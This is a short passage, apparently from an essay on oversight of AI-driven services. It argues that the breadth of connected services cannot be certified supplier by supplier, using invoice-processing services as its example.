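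Unlike computation, breadth is not easy to add up across services. Two connected services that each cover one domain may cover only those two domains, or, like the invoice services, they may be able to do something that neither could do before. An inspector would have to test them together and repeat the tests whenever the company connected another. If the company buys its invoice services from three suppliers, each supplier can truthfully certify that its own product is narrow, but only the company can find out whether anyone reads the invoices.
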